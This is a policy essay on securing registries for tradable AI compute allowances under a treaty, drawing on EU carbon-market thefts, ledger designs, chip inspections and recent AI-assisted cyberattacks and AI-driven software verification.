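Holcim knew the serial numbers of its stolen allowances but could not find out who held most of them. A compute treaty would probably have to be more open. Scher and colleagues design their treaty so that the United States and China can each verify compliance independently. To do that, each would want to see transfers immediately, rather than three years later as the public does in the EU.

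Military computing makes transfers difficult to audit. If a defence ministry's purchase of 100,000 allowances were made public, its rivals would learn that it was planning a large data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, and military data centres might meet similar resistance. As a compromise, each state could have one military account with a published balance and secret transfer details. Auditors could confirm that the balance changed only through recorded transfers, but they could not tell whether the balance matched the number of military chips unless inspectors could enter the sites.

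### Losses and shutdowns

In the carbon market, a firm whose allowances were stolen usually bore the loss unless it could recover them or find a careless buyer to sue. A state whose compute allowances were stolen could lose money and might also suddenly have more chips than its remaining allowances covered. Making it switch off the excess chips would punish the victim, but excusing it would tempt states to fake thefts. A reserve set aside within the cap could replace stolen allowances without raising the total, but an independent body would have to decide which states qualified.

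Compensation is harder without a shared court. *Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the Plan A scenario, objects that the agreement in that scenario mainly makes each side's conduct visible, and that what gets banned then depends on bargaining power. By the same logic, a small state might get no compensation from a powerful state that had received its allowances. If every party paid a deposit in advance, the panel could compensate victims without waiting for the other side to pay.

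The EU stopped transfers everywhere in 2011 because its registries were linked and many had weak logins. A similar closure would do less immediate harm to holders of chip allowances, since existing chips could keep running. But a state might install new chips during the closure and promise to buy the allowances later. The treaty should forbid this. It should also provide a way to trade while the system is down, such as signed paper orders delivered through embassies, so that a state can't stop a rival from buying allowances by keeping the registry offline.

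### A stolen transfer of 100,000 allowances

Suppose States A and B each have 500,000 chips and an allowance for every one. At noon on a Monday, a thief logs in as an official of State A and orders the transfer of 100,000 allowances to a shell company in State C. Under the carbon rules of early 2010, this is what happens:

1. The registry accepts the official's username and password. The central log confirms that State A has the allowances and that the receiving account exists, and the transfer is final within minutes.
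2. The shell company sells the allowances to a dealer that afternoon, and the dealer sells them to a cloud company in State B.
3. State A discovers the theft on Tuesday morning. Its registry can ask others to trace the allowances, but nobody can reverse the transfer or freeze those particular units.
4. The cloud company, which has paid the full price and suspects nothing, installs 100,000 chips.

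State A now has 500,000 chips and 400,000 allowances, while State B has 600,000 of each. Together they exceed the cap by 100,000 chips. Theft of carbon allowances leaves total emissions within the cap, but State A's chips are already installed and will keep running until someone switches them off.

Suppose a treaty allows transfers only to accounts on the sender's list. An official in a second agency must approve every addition to the list and every transfer. Adding an account takes four working days, and each transfer is then held for another 14 days.

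| | Carbon rules of early 2010 | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Logins the thief needs | One | Two, from different agencies |
| Where the allowances can go | Any account in any linked registry | Accounts on State A's list |
| Earliest completion | Monday, within minutes | 18 days later, on a Friday |
| State A notices the next morning | It asks other registries for help | It cancels the order |
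| State A notices after eight days | The allowances may have crossed several borders | It still has ten days to cancel |

Holcim took eight days to write to the Commission. A thief with one login could only propose a new account for the list, but a thief with both logins would succeed if nobody read the notices for 18 days.

An attacker might also send the allowances to an account already on the list. A thief would gain nothing from this, but a hostile state might do it only to put State A in breach just before an inspection. This is a good reason to delay transfers to listed accounts as well.

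State A might even fake a theft. It could secretly sell allowances to an ally, then report them stolen to get replacements from the reserve. If the transfer order had required only a password, nobody could disprove the story. The story would be much harder to believe if officials at two agencies had each signed the order with a device they must physically hold.

### Three ways to keep the ledger

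The best case for one central registry is that a single operator would see every account, apply the same login rules to each and could freeze an allowance in any of them. No state could alter its own balance. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes an international non-profit body to keep a single register of AI chips and their owners, partly because chips move between countries through complex supply chains. Allowances would move even more easily than chips. But rival states would have to trust the operator's staff, software and host country, and one break-in could expose every account.

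National registries with an independent log would suit states that refuse to put their accounts in a foreign database. Each state would check its own account holders and keep their details secret, while the log would be used to check that no allowance was in two places. If State A added 100,000 allowances to its registry, the registry would no longer match the log's copy. The log would be less useful against theft from a registry with weak passwords, as the carbon thefts showed, so the treaty would need to set minimum login rules and let inspectors test them.

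A shared cryptographic ledger goes further, because every party keeps a full copy. Each new group of entries includes a hash, a short code calculated from the previous group, so changing an old entry would break the chain of codes after it. The other parties would notice. Richardson and Xu (2020), in *Carbon Trading with Blockchain*, design such a ledger for emissions trading, with two kinds of token:

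- A government issues permit tokens, each good for one tonne.
- A firm records each tonne it emits as an emission token, but only if an approved verifier also signs.
- To comply, the firm destroys its emission tokens together with at least as many permit tokens.

In a compute version, inspectors could sign for chips. Richardson and Xu also expect a shared ledger to make it harder to count the same unit in two systems, the weakness that let Hungary's used credits return to the market. They argue that addresses without names would let the public see more transactions without revealing who is trading, though in a market with fifty holders it would be easy to guess who made large purchases.

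The protection depends on the number of members. Common methods for agreeing on new entries tolerate *f* dishonest members only if there are at least 3*f* + 1 members, so a group of ten can withstand three dishonest members but a group of two cannot withstand any. If the United States and China were the only members, each would have to sign every entry, and either could stop the ledger by refusing. Richardson and Xu also warn that participants may not trust every issuing authority equally. If buyers doubted one state's allowances, those allowances would sell for less and would no longer be interchangeable with the others.

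A central registry would probably be simplest for a small group of allies. Rivals might do better to keep their national registries and each hold a copy of a signed common log. This would give them much of the protection of a cryptographic ledger without having to put their internal account records on one.

### Frauds a tamper-proof ledger would accept

A tamper-proof ledger protects past entries from alteration but cannot establish that whoever made them had the right to do so. If a thief steals the secret key that signs State A's orders, every copy of the ledger will record the theft as a valid transfer. Permanence may make the theft harder to reverse, because the parties cannot correct the entry and must record a new transfer back to State A. If the thief controls the receiving account, the return transfer requires either the thief's cooperation or a rule that lets the parties override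 an account's key.

Sham account holders pass in the same way. The ledger can show that one key sent allowances to another, but not whether the company behind the second key is just a front for a hidden buyer. Richardson and Xu quote the maxim "garbage in, garbage out" about false information from the real world. Their verifier adds a second signature, but a dishonest state could tell its own verifier to sign, so an inspector from another country would be a better second signatory than a domestic one.

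Carousel traders owned the allowances they sold, so even a perfect ledger would have recorded their trades as valid. The same fraud could occur in sales of compute allowances between companies if sellers collected value added tax. If buyers also paid through the ledger, its software could send the tax directly to the treasury, but traders could agree on a low official price and settle the rest privately. It would be simpler to use the reverse charge, which makes buyers account for the tax instead of sellers.

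### AI-assisted attacks on registries

Attackers can now look for weak registries with much less effort than the carbon thieves needed. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the rise on 24 November and said it began in September. The attackers use programs, many originally built for security testing, that direct AI agents to search systems for weaknesses. The NCSC found that the agents work faster than people and learn immediately from failed attempts, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. It thought good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

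Attackers still use the methods of 2010. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC's annual report traces 88% of incidents at large organisations to four routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Requiring a second approver on a separate device is therefore still a good defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists other measures a registry could easily adopt, such as limits on how fast people can open accounts and decoy credentials that no honest user would use. A dummy account holding a few thousand worthless allowances could also serve as a decoy.

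The likely attackers are also stronger than the carbon thieves. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC's head believes states were linked to about 75% of the more than 200 incidents affecting critical UK infrastructure in the year to May 2026. The finding that attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses may also not hold for long. In December the NCSC published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

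A cyberattack on the European Commission, which runs the Union Registry, shows the risk to a central operator. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports that the Commission detected the attack on 22 October and took several applications offline as a precaution. Some were still down almost a month later, according to the Associated Press's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026). The Commission has not named the registry among the affected systems. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing Euronews, reported in December that EU officials suspected a group backed by China, though the Commission had not officially blamed anyone. A compute registry might have to defend itself against one of its own member states.

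AI can also strengthen a registry's defences. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Unlike a test, which tries particular inputs, a formal proof covers every input within stated limits. According to RBC-Ukraine, Claude proved that 239 entry points into these libraries would not crash under certain conditions, and a separate program checked the proofs. The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. A registry that serves many users at once would be considerably harder to verify.

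Proofs would be especially useful between rivals because neither side would have to trust the other's programmers. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a small, separately verified program can reject any invalid proof, no matter who or what wrote it. State A and State B could each run their own checker on the same registry code. They would still need to confirm that the registry was actually running that code.

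Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to defining what the software should do. For a registry, the parties might want to prove that no transfer can happen until two different officials have approved it and 14 days have passed. The proof would not rule out that a thief had deceived both officials. If the rule did not stop one official from registering twice under different names, the software could satisfy it and still let one person empty the account.

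Writing down its registry's rules could also help a treaty body make AI reviews of the registry's code much more effective. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known bugs, each of which made a program break one of its own rules. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them when it reviewed only the source code, and 20 when researchers also told it the rules. Attackers would benefit too if the treaty body published both the rules and the code, so it should run the reviews and fix the bugs before publishing anything.

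### Would inspected data centres make theft pointless?

An opponent of elaborate registry controls could argue that the money should go to inspectors instead, because a stolen allowance is nearly useless without chips. The UN brief on verification describes computing power as easier to detect and restrict than data or algorithms. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so a thief with 100,000 allowances would need about $3.1 billion worth of chips and a monitored facility to run them in.

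The argument holds for a thief who wants to use the allowances, but carbon thieves stole allowances to sell them. In the example, the cloud company in State B has real chips in a declared building and an allowance for each one, so its inspectors find nothing wrong. The inspectors in State A find 100,000 chips too many, so the victim appears to be over its limit. Good inspections may make theft more profitable, because a company has no reason to buy an allowance unless someone counts its chips.

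A hostile state bent on sabotage does not need any chips either, because the transfer alone is enough to put State A in breach or make other states distrust the registry.

Inspections also have gaps. Scher and Thiergart think that secret data centres may be difficult to find and prefer to track the chips themselves. They warn that many small sites could work together on one large training run. If each site held 5,000 chips, for example, 20 sites could hide 100,000. Remote checks are weaker than visits. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that an operator could stage a video inspection or generate the pictures with AI. A chip could report its own location, but Scher and Thiergart explain that anyone who extracted its secret key could fake the report. Anthropic's tests found a flaw in Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could have let it run unverified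 software. Its developers have since fixed the flaw.

These gaps weaken the cap, but they do not make stolen allowances more valuable, because the owner of a hidden chip doesn't need an allowance. If states had to choose between counting chips and securing the ledger, they should therefore count chips first.

That order could change if the ledger controlled chips directly. One of the tools Al Ramiah and colleagues list is offline licensing, under which a chip needs a digital licence to keep working. If software issued licences automatically to whoever held the allowances, a thief who also had access to chips could use stolen allowances at once. An inspector might not realise anything was wrong until the real owner complained.

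States probably won't have to choose between securing the registry and inspecting data centres. The security measures that many EU registries lacked in 2011 were cheap. Protecting a registry from hostile states would cost far more, but probably still very little compared with placing inspectors in every large data centre. Inspectors would also make the registry safer if they confirmed the holder's identity and approval in person before a large transfer became final.
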